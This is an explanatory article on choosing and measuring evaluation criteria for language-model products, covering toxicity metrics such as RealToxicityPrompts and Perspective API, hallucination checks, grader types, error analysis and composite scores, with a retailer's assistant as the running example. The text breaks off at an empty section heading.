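# Choosing evaluation criteria for language models: toxicity, hallucination rate and style-guide adherence

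## Criteria, metrics and graders: the basic terms

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow a given input. Companies build chat assistants, summarisers and writing tools on such models. Developers need to know whether a product's output is good enough before they release it and after every change. Evaluation means defining "good enough" and measuring whether the product reaches it. Three qualities come up in many evaluations: how toxic the output is (insulting, hateful or otherwise abusive), how often it contains hallucinations (claims stated as fact that are false or lack support), and how well it follows a style guide (an organisation's rules for how its texts should read).

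Ordinary software tests do not carry over well to language models. A function that adds sales tax always returns the same sum for the same price, so one correct result settles that case. A language model can return different text for the same input, as OpenAI's developer guide *Evaluation best practices* points out. Customers also phrase the same request in many ways, so one good reply shows very little. A developer can instead estimate the share of replies that have a given fault, over many prompts (inputs to the model) and repeated runs. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates that a system that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A test can therefore pass one day and fail the next even though the product hasn't changed.

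Suppose a retailer puts an assistant on its website. A customer asks, "Can I send back a jacket I have worn once?" Software fetches the matching help pages, and a language model uses them to write a reply. The retailer's style guide limits replies to 120 words, bans exclamation marks and calls for a warm tone when a customer complains. A toxic reply would insult or demean the customer or anyone else. A reply with a hallucination might promise 60 days for returns when the help page allows 30. A reply that adheres to the style guide would follow its rules on length, punctuation and tone.

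### From a concept to a number

A criterion is a quality that the output should have, stated in words, such as "does not insult the customer". In that form it can't yet be counted. Social scientists have long had the same difficulty with ideas such as democracy and socioeconomic status, and evaluators of language models have borrowed their method. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), written for political scientists, separates arguments about what a concept means from arguments about how well someone has measured it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies measurement theory to fairness in computer systems, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts Adcock and Collier's scheme to generative AI. For a product team, the chain from criterion to measurement has five links.

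| Link | What it settles | The retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The broad idea, with all its competing meanings | Toxicity, with the criterion "does not insult the customer" |
| Construct | One explicit definition | A reply that calls a person or group stupid, dishonest or inferior, outright or by clear implication |
| Operationalisation | The prompts, the grader and the counting rule | 5,000 questions from last month's log; a grader that applies the definition; each reply counts once, however many insults it contains |
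| Metric | The number that results | 3 of 5,000 replies, or 0.06% |
| Release threshold | The rate above which a release fails | 0.1% |

Moving from concept to construct takes more work than it appears to in the table. Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as their worked case. This covers every group and every view of what demeans people, so they first pick some groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and a general definition, which is still too loose to score. They then draw on research in sociolinguistics and neighbouring fields for recognisable patterns, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The amount of demeaning text in an output is the sum of the counts for each pattern. Operationalisation begins only after this work has been done on paper. The team chooses annotators, writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples,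 runs a pilot round to expose ambiguities, and sets a procedure for adding up the labels. They often have to go back and revise the definition because of cost or practical problems at this stage.

A written construct also lets more people critique the evaluation. Someone with a disability who has never seen evaluation code can read the list of patterns and object that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational", in which case the construct needs revising. An engineer may accept the list but find a bug that drops one pattern from the total, which is a problem to fix in the operationalisation.

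Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a concept to a tool for measuring it. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both give only a general definition of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, who had to use their own ideas about, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. The tests still produce scores that look exact, but it is hard to tell what those scores measure.

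### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. As an example of poor reliability, Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model of teaching effectiveness that scored a New York teacher with 26 years' experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching rarely changes that much in a year. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating a metric as a measure of its construct.

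Validity failures are harder to see because the measurements may still be consistent. In the United States, several models that select patients for extra medical support use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Costs are easy to record and anyone can check them. But when two people are equally sick, the one with worse access to doctors has lower costs, so the models pass over the patients with the least access. Repeating the measurement would never expose this problem. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the general point with the example of measuring height, where the average of many readings approaches a person's true height only if the ruler has no bias.

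Graders of language-model output can also be consistent yet miss changes that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether seven model judges (language models prompted to label or score another model's output) could tell when a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits to the claims altered only wording or layout, while other small edits changed the right verdict, for example by turning a method that may help in one river basin into one that helps in all of them. Human annotators, not models, decided which verdicts should change. With all seven set to a similar level of consistency, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered.

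Overstatement in science is subtle, and the same judges might do far better at spotting a blunt insult to a customer. But the logic still applies. Chen and colleagues also prove formally that a judge's steadiness under irrelevant edits sets no upper or lower limit on how often it responds to relevant ones, so a developer has to test both.

Agreement between judges can mislead in the same way. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another on how comprehensive an answer was far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). Because the annotators agreed so little, their average is an unreliable reference, and the weak correlation may be partly due to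 them as well as to the judges. The comparison was meant to test whether the judges could replace the humans, and its results still don't support doing so.

Validity is a matter of degree and depends on how a metric is used. There may be strong evidence that a toxicity score is valid for newspaper comments but little evidence that it is valid for replies about refunds. A team that borrows a metric therefore has to gather new evidence for its own use, such as an expert review of the definition or a check that the metric predicts complaints.

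### Four kinds of grader

The grader is the part of an operationalisation that labels an output. Developers can choose from four kinds. The cheapest is a code check, a short program that counts words or searches for a character. It costs almost nothing per reply and always gives the same result for the same text. It suits the retailer's 120-word limit and its ban on exclamation marks. It works badly when good answers can take many forms. For example, a check for the phrase "30 days" would fail a reply that says "a month from delivery", which is correct if the help page uses both phrases.

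A trained classifier is a smaller model that has learned from many labelled examples to sort text into categories. It usually returns a score between 0 and 1, and the developer sets a flagging threshold, the score above which an output counts as toxic. The release threshold is separate and limits the rate of flagged outputs. The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. It responds in about a tenth of a second, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Classifiers are well suited to checking a very large volume of text for one fixed quality.

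The drawback of a classifier is that it depends on its training labels, which determine what it measures. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found that Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion, but Jigsaw told its annotators that either feature was enough. Users who read the definition therefore misunderstood what the score measured.

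People are the most flexible graders, but also the slowest and most expensive. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost about 8.3 US cents and a label from the language model GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. At those prices, 10,000 labels would cost about $830 from people and $10 from the model. A retailer should expect to pay more for both, because checking for hallucinations requires reading the help page as well as the reply, and an experienced editor charges more than a crowdworker.

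*Define success criteria and build evaluations*, Anthropic's guidance for developers who use its models, recommends avoiding human grading where possible, while the company's guide to evaluating agents treats human judgement as the gold standard. A team can follow both by having people label a modest sample, then using that sample to check a cheaper grader that handles most of the outputs.

The cheaper grader is usually a model judge. It can apply a written definition, compare a reply with a help page and assess tone, none of which a code check can do, and a developer can change the definition by editing a prompt instead of collecting new training labels. It costs more than code, and its verdicts can vary from run to run. OpenAI says that strong judges such as GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, agree with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. It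 also warns that judges tend to favour longer answers and can be swayed by the order of the answers. Because the 80% figure concerns which answers people prefer, it is weak evidence that a judge will notice the retailer's most expensive kind of mistake, a single wrong number in an otherwise excellent reply.

### A success criterion taken apart

Anthropic advises developers to choose criteria that are specific, measurable, achievable and relevant to the product's purpose. It says this is possible even for "hazy" topics such as safety. It gives "Safe outputs" as an example of a bad criterion and suggests requiring instead that less than 0.1% of outputs in 10,000 trials be "flagged for toxicity by the content filter", which allows at most nine flagged outputs.

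This is an improvement because two people could run the test and agree on whether the product passed. But it supplies a metric and a release threshold while omitting most of the links that come before them.

It does not specify the prompts. Ten thousand polite questions about delivery times will draw out fewer insults than ten thousand messages from furious customers or people trying to provoke the assistant. It also leaves unclear whether 10,000 trials means 10,000 different prompts or 100 prompts run 100 times each. Elsewhere in the same guidance, Anthropic tells developers to mirror the real distribution of tasks and include difficult cases. This helps, but a team must still decide how many difficult cases to include, and that decision will affect the rate.

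Toxicity has no definition, so whatever the content filter detects becomes the definition. A filter that reacts to swear words will flag a reply that quotes a customer's swearing but pass one that coldly tells the customer to learn to read.

"The content filter" could be any of dozens of products, at any flagging threshold and in any version. The version alone can matter a great deal. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which Jigsaw retrained Perspective without notice and researchers then rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts. The prompts had not changed, but about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

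The filter's mistakes can also change the result. If it wrongly flags one clean reply in 200, an assistant that never insults anybody will still collect about 50 flags in 10,000 replies and fail. If it never flags a clean reply but catches only half of the real insults, an assistant that produces 18 insulting replies will collect about nine flags and pass. More trials cannot correct either error, because both are systematic. Anthropic recommends many automatically graded questions over a few graded by hand, which is sensible for common faults. With a limit of 0.1%, though, a filter that wrongly flags even one clean reply in a thousand produces enough false flags to reach the limit.

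The limit is also a choice. Another example in the same guidance, for a system that classifies the sentiment of Twitter posts, requires 99.5% of outputs to be non-toxic, which allows five times as many toxic outputs as the 0.1% limit. Anthropic gives no reason for either figure. A count of nine in one sample also would not prove that the long-run rate is below 0.1%.

With the gaps filled, the retailer's criterion might run as follows. The team draws 10,000 questions at random from the past month's log and generates one reply to each. A named version of a model judge checks the replies against the written definition of an insult, and two trained staff members review every reply it flags. The release fails if they confirm insults in ten or more replies. The staff review would remove most of the false flags but would not catch insults the judge missed, so the staff would also have to read a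 sample of the replies the judge passed.

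## Choosing which criteria to measure

The criterion about insults came from a general worry about language models, not from anything the retailer's assistant had done. A team that chooses criteria this way may measure a fault its product never has and miss one that customers meet every day. The alternative is error analysis, in which people read a sample of the product's outputs, note what is wrong with each, and derive the criteria from their notes. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call it the most important activity in evaluation. Their advice is based on their own projects and on teaching thousands of engineers and product managers, not on controlled comparisons.

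### Error analysis on 100 replies

Suppose the retailer draws 100 conversations at random from last month's log and keeps the question, the help pages the software fetched, and the reply from each. Husain and Shankar would instead have an AI agent group the conversations by similarity and pick a varied sample, which should turn up more kinds of failure for the same amount of reading. But the retailer also wants to know how common each failure is, and a varied sample can't show that because it over-represents unusual questions.

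Before launch, the team has no log to draw on, so it has to invent questions. *AI Evals*, the longer guide by the same two writers, warns that just asking a model for test questions yields generic, repetitive ones. It suggests listing the ways customers differ, such as topic and mood, and writing about 20 combinations by hand ("late parcel, furious, second message"). A model can then add more combinations and, in a separate step, turn each into a question. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You’re Skimping On* also recommends generating questions before launch and examining every reply by hand. Invented questions can expose a fault, but the team can't use them to estimate how often real customers will encounter it.

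One person who knows the customers well, perhaps the head of customer service, reads the replies and writes a free-form note on anything that makes a reply less useful, for example, "Parcel arrived smashed. Reply opens with 'Great question'." The reader doesn't use a checklist yet, because people using one tend to miss problems that aren't on it. The reader describes the problems first and looks for causes later. *AI Evals* recommends reviewing at least the first 30 conversations without help from a model, because its guesses could bias the reader. After that, an agent can search for similar cases, which the reader accepts or rejects. The reader continues until new conversations stop revealing new kinds of failure, and the guide suggests a pool of about 100.

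The reader then groups the notes into failure types, and a model can help with this too. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, describes a tool that updates the list of types as a person annotates and checks earlier conversations for each new pattern. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) goes further by having a model summarise and label each incorrect answer, then merge the labels into categories. That method starts from answers already known to be wrong, but much of the retailer's work is deciding which replies are wrong.

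In this example, 56 replies have no faults and 44 have one each. The team counts the faults and gives each type a severity weight of 1, 5 or 25, a scale borrowed from translation.

| Failure type | Replies out of 100 | Severity weight | Count × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price, deadline or condition | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Claims to have done something it cannot do, such as cancel an order | 2 | 25 | 50 |
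| Cheerful reply to a complaint | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Answers a different question | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Leaves out the next step, such as the returns form | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| Longer than 120 words | 11 | 1 | 11 |

Missing next steps would come first and false claims of action last in a ranking by frequency alone. False claims move up to second when severity is also considered, because a customer who wrongly believes an order is cancelled will not cancel it. This order is provisional because the counts are small. Two cases in 100 are consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

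Some of these types need a repair more than a criterion. The team finds that its instructions to the model never asked for a next step, and that the replies to the wrong question came from a faulty search of the help pages. *AI Evals* advises fixing such obvious gaps before building graders for them. For the rest, the team writes four criteria:

- Every price, deadline and condition matches the help page.
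- The reply does not claim an action that the assistant cannot take.
- A reply to a complaint acknowledges the problem before anything else.
- The reply has at most 120 words.

### Ready-made lists and rare harms

Many teams start from a vendor's list. Grafana Labs' *GenAI evaluations* offers built-in checks for hallucination, toxicity and bias. Arize, another monitoring vendor, supplies ready-made model judges and reports that they all reach an F1 score of at least 85% on benchmarks. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real faults that the judge finds. These checks are easy to switch on, and a benchmark result is better than no evidence.

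In the retailer's sample, a good hallucination check might catch the five wrong terms and the two false claims to have taken an action. The toxicity and bias checks would find nothing, and the other 37 faulty replies would pass all three. According to *AI Evals*, the company Nurture Boss reviewed conversations with its apartment-letting assistant and found problems with rescheduling appointments and handing customers over to staff, which a general list of criteria is unlikely to include. *Should I use “ready-to-use” evaluation metrics?* (2025) argues that good scores on generic metrics create false confidence, and that these metrics should be used only for exploration, such as finding conversations worth reading.

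General advice about priorities can also be wrong for a particular application. Commey (2026), in *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, rates harmlessness and helpfulness as highly important for customer support, but correctness and groundedness (whether the sources support each claim) as only moderately important. That ranking looks wrong for a retailer whose assistant misstates the retailer's terms in one reply out of 20.

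Error analysis tends to miss harm that is rare but severe. If one reply in 1,000 insults a customer, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no insults. At 50,000 conversations a month, the assistant would insult about 50 people. The vendor's toxicity check is useful here because it can run on far more replies than anyone will read.

Other severe harms may be on neither list. A data scientist interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from outcomes the company wants to prevent. The team identifies the hazards that could lead to those outcomes, turns them into requirements and attaches a test to each requirement. The retailer might decide that the assistant must never tell a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use. Its team can test this by writing questions about recalled products and checking the assistant's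 answers, even if no such reply appears in the log.

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and 14 of them described refining broad ideas into criteria through user feedback, expert opinion and their own reading of outputs. They tended to keep a few metrics that they could act on. In an earlier survey of people who evaluate text generation, mostly academics, 54% favoured using as many metrics as possible. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that tailoring both the prompts and the criteria to a user can change which of two models ranks higher.

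### Criteria drift

Even criteria drawn from real outputs may change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners to build a set of checks with EvalGen. This tool suggests criteria, writes candidate graders and compares their results with the user's own thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

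Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Two others interpreted "no hashtags" differently. One did not want the model to extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while the other wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code check, which searched for the hashtag character and so matched only the second participant's grades.

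Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. The researchers conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria until people have judged some outputs. This is a strong claim for a study of nine volunteers, most of whom worked on a task that was not their own. The researchers also doubt that more time would have ended the drift, but the study was too short to test this.

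Later studies mostly had similar findings. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first, watched 12 practitioners refine scores that a model had given to essays, CVs, products or patient records. These practitioners also discovered criteria gradually as they looked at results, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an observational study of a chatbot project, the experts' criteria became more descriptive when they reviewed real replies alongside a model judge's ratings.

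There is also some evidence that having people choose the criteria improves the result. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen, using criteria they had chosen themselves, with a fully automatic system on 100 product descriptions. EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the automatic system's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On a second task, with medical transcripts, both systems caught a third of the bad outputs, but EvalGen needed fewer checks.

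But drift can also make criteria worse. The human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) merged several criteria into a few overall impressions, drifted between rounds, and favored long answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. Someone at the retailer who has read 20 overlong replies may also start to find 140 words reasonable. When the team changes a criterion, it should record why, and ask whether the change reflects what customers need or only what the model tends to produce. It should also regrade earlier replies using the new criterion.

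### Limits, scales and weights

For each criterion, the team has to decide whether it is a limit that a release must meet or something to improve over time. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study separated criteria that "must absolutely pass" from those where some failure is tolerable. The retailer sets a limit on false claims that an action was taken, and aims to shorten replies over time. It also tracks completeness so that replies don't get shorter by leaving things out.

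A limit on serious errors works badly when it is set as a share of all errors. In one of its sample criteria, Anthropic asks that 90% of a system's errors cause inconvenience rather than "egregious error". A system with ten errors, two of them egregious, fails because only 80% of its errors are minor. If it makes another ten errors, all trivial, it reaches 90% and passes, although it has become worse. A limit on egregious errors per 1,000 outputs avoids this problem.

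The next choice is between pass/fail and a graded scale. *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) argues that annotators disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and default to the middle of the scale, and that graded ratings need larger samples to show a real change. When a quality varies by degree, several pass/fail checks can replace the scale, such as whether each of five expected facts appears. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* recommends pass/fail for objective criteria and comparing two outputs, with ties allowed, for subjective ones.

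*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides some support for using scales. Twelve graduate students and a set of models scored the same 150 items on three numerical scales, and people and models agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study helps a team choose between scales but provides little evidence about pass/fail. Pass/fail suits the retailer's check for wrong deadlines, but it loses information about length because replies of 125 and 400 words both fail. A code check can record the word count instead.

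Severity weights restore some of the detail that pass/fail scoring loses. The scale of 1, 5 and 25 comes from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark each error in a translation and rate its severity. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) describes the usual penalties as 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 25 for a critical one, though the penalty for a minor fluency error may be only 0.1. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) uses 5 for major errors, 1 for minor ones and 0.1 for punctuation. Whoever sets these weights is deciding, rather than measuring, how many small errors are as bad as one large one.

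*LQM* (2026), which adapts the scheme, adds up the weights, divides by the number of words and converts the result to a score:

score = max(0, 100 × (1 − sum of weights ÷ number of words))

A 100-word text with one critical error scores 75, and so does one with 25 minor errors. Dividing the error penalty by length makes sense for translations, whose length depends on the original. It would be a mistake for the retailer, because padding a 50-word reply with one critical error to 100 words would raise its score from 50 to 75.

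### How a composite score hides a severe failure

Managers often want one number. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees chose F1 for that reason, so that people who didn't know what it meant could still follow it. But in a single score, gains on minor criteria can outweigh losses on serious ones. Suppose the retailer changes the assistant's instructions to improve tone and brevity, then compares the old version (A) with the new one (B) on its four criteria.

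| Per 100 replies | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong price, deadline or condition | 5 | 9 |
| False claim of action | 2 | 4 |
| Cheerful reply to a complaint | 8 | 2 |
| Longer than 120 words | 11 | 1 |
| Average of the four pass rates | 93.5% | 96% |
| Replies that pass all four checks | 74% | 84% |
| Sum of severity weights (lower is better) | 226 | 336 |

The average pass rate improves even though serious failures rise from 7 to 13. *AI Evals* recommends using the share of outputs that pass every check instead, but that share also improves here, and only the severity-weighted sum gets worse.

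Weights can fail too. Suppose version C matches A except that it makes three errors about terms instead of five and insults one customer, and an insult also has a weight of 25. C's weighted sum is 201, better than A's 226, because the two fewer errors about terms subtract 50 and the insult adds only 25.

*AI Evals* suggests separate pass-all rates for failures that should block a release and those the team can tolerate. This reveals the problem with version B, whose rate on the serious checks falls from 93% to 87%. It doesn't reveal the problem with version C, which has six serious failures to A's seven. If the retailer will not accept an insult in return for any improvement elsewhere, insults need their own line in the report and their own release threshold.

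A team can score each criterion separately and still keep the list short. Anthropic gives the example of Descript, a video-editing company that built its tests around three aims: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well".

### Minimum evaluation sets

Commey proposes a minimum set of tests for three kinds of product. The core set applies to every product and has 50 to 200 cases covering common requests and known difficulties. About a fifth are edge cases, and a few are deliberate attacks, such as messages designed to override the assistant's instructions. Automated code checks cover format, required fields and banned content. Free text also needs at least one metric based on meaning, and people label 25 to 50 examples to check whether the automatic scores reflect real quality.

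Products that look up documents before answering, as the retailer's assistant does, need two more criteria. One measures how well the search works, for example by the share of relevant pages that appear among the top results. The other measures whether the retrieved documents support the answer. If the assistant correctly says that the shop delivers to Ireland but the pages it fetched never mention Ireland, the reply fails.

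The third set is for agents, which are systems that take actions with software tools. It adds tests of whole multi-step tasks, a success rate for each tool, and a sealed environment where mistakes do no damage. Commey also recommends human review during testing when the stakes are high.

These sets are a useful minimum, but at the sizes Commey suggests, they can reliably detect only large changes. Commey roughly estimates that detecting a difference of five percentage points takes 400 to 600 cases per version. A set of 100 could easily miss the rise in serious failures from 7% to 13% in version B. The sets also list kinds of test but leave the criteria to the team, which still has to decide what counts as "banned content".

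The retailer would start with the core set and the additions for document search. If it later lets the assistant cancel orders, it will also need the tests for agents. One of its criteria will then change, because "I have cancelled your order" will sometimes be true, and a code check can compare the claim with the order system.

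## Measuring toxicity

Evaluators use "toxicity" to mean at least three things, and a team has to choose one before measuring it. The first is Jigsaw's definition, rudeness that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. The second is hate speech, which attacks people for a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or disability, and can do so in polite language. The third is breach of a content policy, an organisation's written list of what it does not allow. Such a list may cover insults and hate, as well as other text, such as advice on committing a crime.

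### One sentence, three definitions

The sentence "Chess players are idiots" is toxic by Jigsaw's definition, since it is rude and might well make a chess player leave a conversation. It isn't hate speech, because playing chess is not a protected characteristic, but some policies may still prohibit it. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free service that checks text against 13 categories of harm, uses chess players as its example of an unprotected group and classifies hateful remarks about them as harassment. Two other texts draw the boundaries between these categories differently.

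| Text | Jigsaw's toxicity | Hate speech | OpenAI's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chess players are idiots" | Yes | No | Yes, harassment |
| A calm claim that people with darker skin are worth less | Arguable: no rude words, but it may drive readers away | Yes | Yes, hate |
| A friendly explanation of how to shoplift | No | No | Yes, illicit advice |

The second text paraphrases an item from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hateful and harmless statements. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) gives that item as an example of implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs or swearing. The retailer defines an insult as a reply that calls a person or group stupid, dishonest or inferior. This definition covers the first two texts but not the third.

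A metric that works for one construct may fail for another. In their 2026 paper on Perspective API, Hartmann and colleagues describe studies of hate speech, political incivility and model safety that all used Jigsaw's toxicity score without mentioning the mismatch between the score and what they were studying.

Jigsaw's definition also includes a prediction that readers will leave, and the evidence for it is mixed. Hartmann and colleagues point to a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so toxicity apparently keeps some readers there longer. The definition suits a comment section better than a shop, where a customer who wants a refund may put up with a rude reply.

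### RealToxicityPrompts

The classic operationalisation dates from 2020, when language models mostly continued whatever text they received instead of answering questions. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, therefore tested how models finish sentences. Their procedure had six steps:

1. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective, and sampled 25,000 from each quarter of the scale from 0 to 1.
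2. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt, about 12 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).
3. They scored the prompts separately and called a prompt toxic if it scored above 0.5. This gave about 22,000 toxic prompts and 77,000 non-toxic ones.
4. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt, each up to 20 tokens long.
5. Perspective scored every continuation.
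6. The researchers calculated two metrics, separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts.

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

| Prompt | Scores of the five continuations | Highest score | At least one toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
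| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.05, 0.62, 0.15 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.08, 0.12, 0.31, 0.04, 0.22 | 0.31 | No |
| C | 0.55, 0.90, 0.71, 0.12, 0.66 | 0.90 | Yes |
| D | 0.02, 0.49, 0.11, 0.07, 0.30 | 0.49 | No |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.31 + 0.90 + 0.49) ÷ 4 = 0.58. Two of the four prompts have at least one toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 0.5. Only five of the 20 continuations are toxic, so the toxic fraction is 0.25. The toxic fraction is the main toxicity metric of HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models on many kinds of task.

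GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.52 on non-toxic ones. Its toxicity probability was 0.87 and 0.50. Half of the harmless prompts therefore led to at least one toxic continuation, which sounds like a model that is toxic half the time. It isn't, because 25 attempts give an uncommon fault many chances to appear. If every continuation had the same chance p of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 would be

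1 − (1 − p)^25

and this reaches 0.5 when p is only about 2.7%. (Prompts differ in how risky they are, so the true average for GPT-3 must be somewhat higher.) With five continuations per prompt, as in HELM, the same p gives a toxicity probability of 13%. Two toxicity probabilities are comparable only if both tests used the same number of continuations.

The worst of 25 attempts shows what a user might see if they keep trying to provoke the assistant. Most of the retailer's customers will see only one reply to each question, so the toxic fraction is more relevant to them. *GLaM* (2021), which used the same prompts to evaluate a Google model, warned that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application.

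Gehman and colleagues also checked Perspective against their own judgement. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 human-written documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The correlation between their ratings and Perspective's scores also fell, from 0.83 to 0.65. Perspective was trained on readers' comments from Wikipedia and news sites, but the test used it to score machine-written text.

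### What Perspective's scores meant

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers compared it with other detectors in 83 of them, and used it to evaluate language models in 61, measure online debate in 50 and filter training text in 29. The other 18 were critiques. Researchers will need another tool for this work, because Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure and offers no direct help with migration.

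The review concludes that Perspective was never fit for such a central role. One problem is that Jigsaw calibrated Perspective's scores (adjusted them to match observed frequencies) on a set of texts of which half were toxic, and real collections of text are rarely so evenly split. Because the scores were calibrated, Gehman and colleagues read them as the probability that a text is toxic, but that reading holds at best for a balanced set. Suppose that 90% of texts scoring 0.9 in such a set are toxic, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the retailer's log has one toxic text for every 99 clean ones, the odds for a text with the same score fall to 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. This assumes that the toxic and clean texts in the log otherwise resemble Jigsaw's.

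Researchers then had to choose a flagging threshold. Gehman and colleagues chose 0.5, others chose 0.7, and many papers did not report their choice. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) chose 0.82 for Detoxify, a similar open classifier, after reading and labelling a set of posts, which is a better reason than most. In the four-prompt example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 halves the toxicity probability to 0.25 and cuts the toxic fraction from 0.25 to 0.10, even though the outputs are the same.

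Perspective also scored each text without its context. A customer might ask, "Are people who return clothes just thieves?" and the assistant might answer, "Mostly, yes," which looks harmless on its own. Hartmann and colleagues add that the tool processed only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. A 120-word reply runs to about 700 characters, so an insult in the last sentence would not have affected the score.

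These problems also affected how well the scores matched human judgement. Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective with human coding of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. At the best possible flagging threshold, its F1 score was 0.33. A grader would get that score if it found a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags were correct. The study doesn't show how well Perspective detects toxicity as Jigsaw defined it, because political incivility is a different construct, but many researchers had used the score to measure political incivility.

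*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) also found that people saw clear differences in civility between three US news programmes, while Perspective could not reliably tell the programmes apart. Perspective's scores were mostly noise in the range from civil to borderline, where nearly all of a shop assistant's replies would fall.

### Silent retraining

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain the model, since slurs and coded language change, but users could not ask for an older version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) by rescoring old texts. They reported the 49% fall in toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, though the counts in their table (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%. The highest quarter of the scale held 25,000 sentences in 2020 and about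 5,000 in 2023.

Scores for the models fell too. Pozzobon's (2023) summary of the work reports that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts dropped from 0.75 to 0.62, although the continuations were the same ones generated in 2020. Anyone who compared a new model with GPT-3's published score would have credited the new model with a 0.13 improvement that came from the change in the grader.

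The change was also uneven, so it altered how models ranked against each other. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published outputs of all 37 models in HELM, which was then about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which changed the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, where first is the least toxic, because its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

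They recommend rescoring old outputs before any comparison and recording the date of every score. A benchmark that adds models over time should also keep a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the grader rescores whenever a new model is added. If those scores change, the older models need rescoring too. Perspective's closure rules out such rescoring for anything scored only with that tool.

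### Identity, dialect and language

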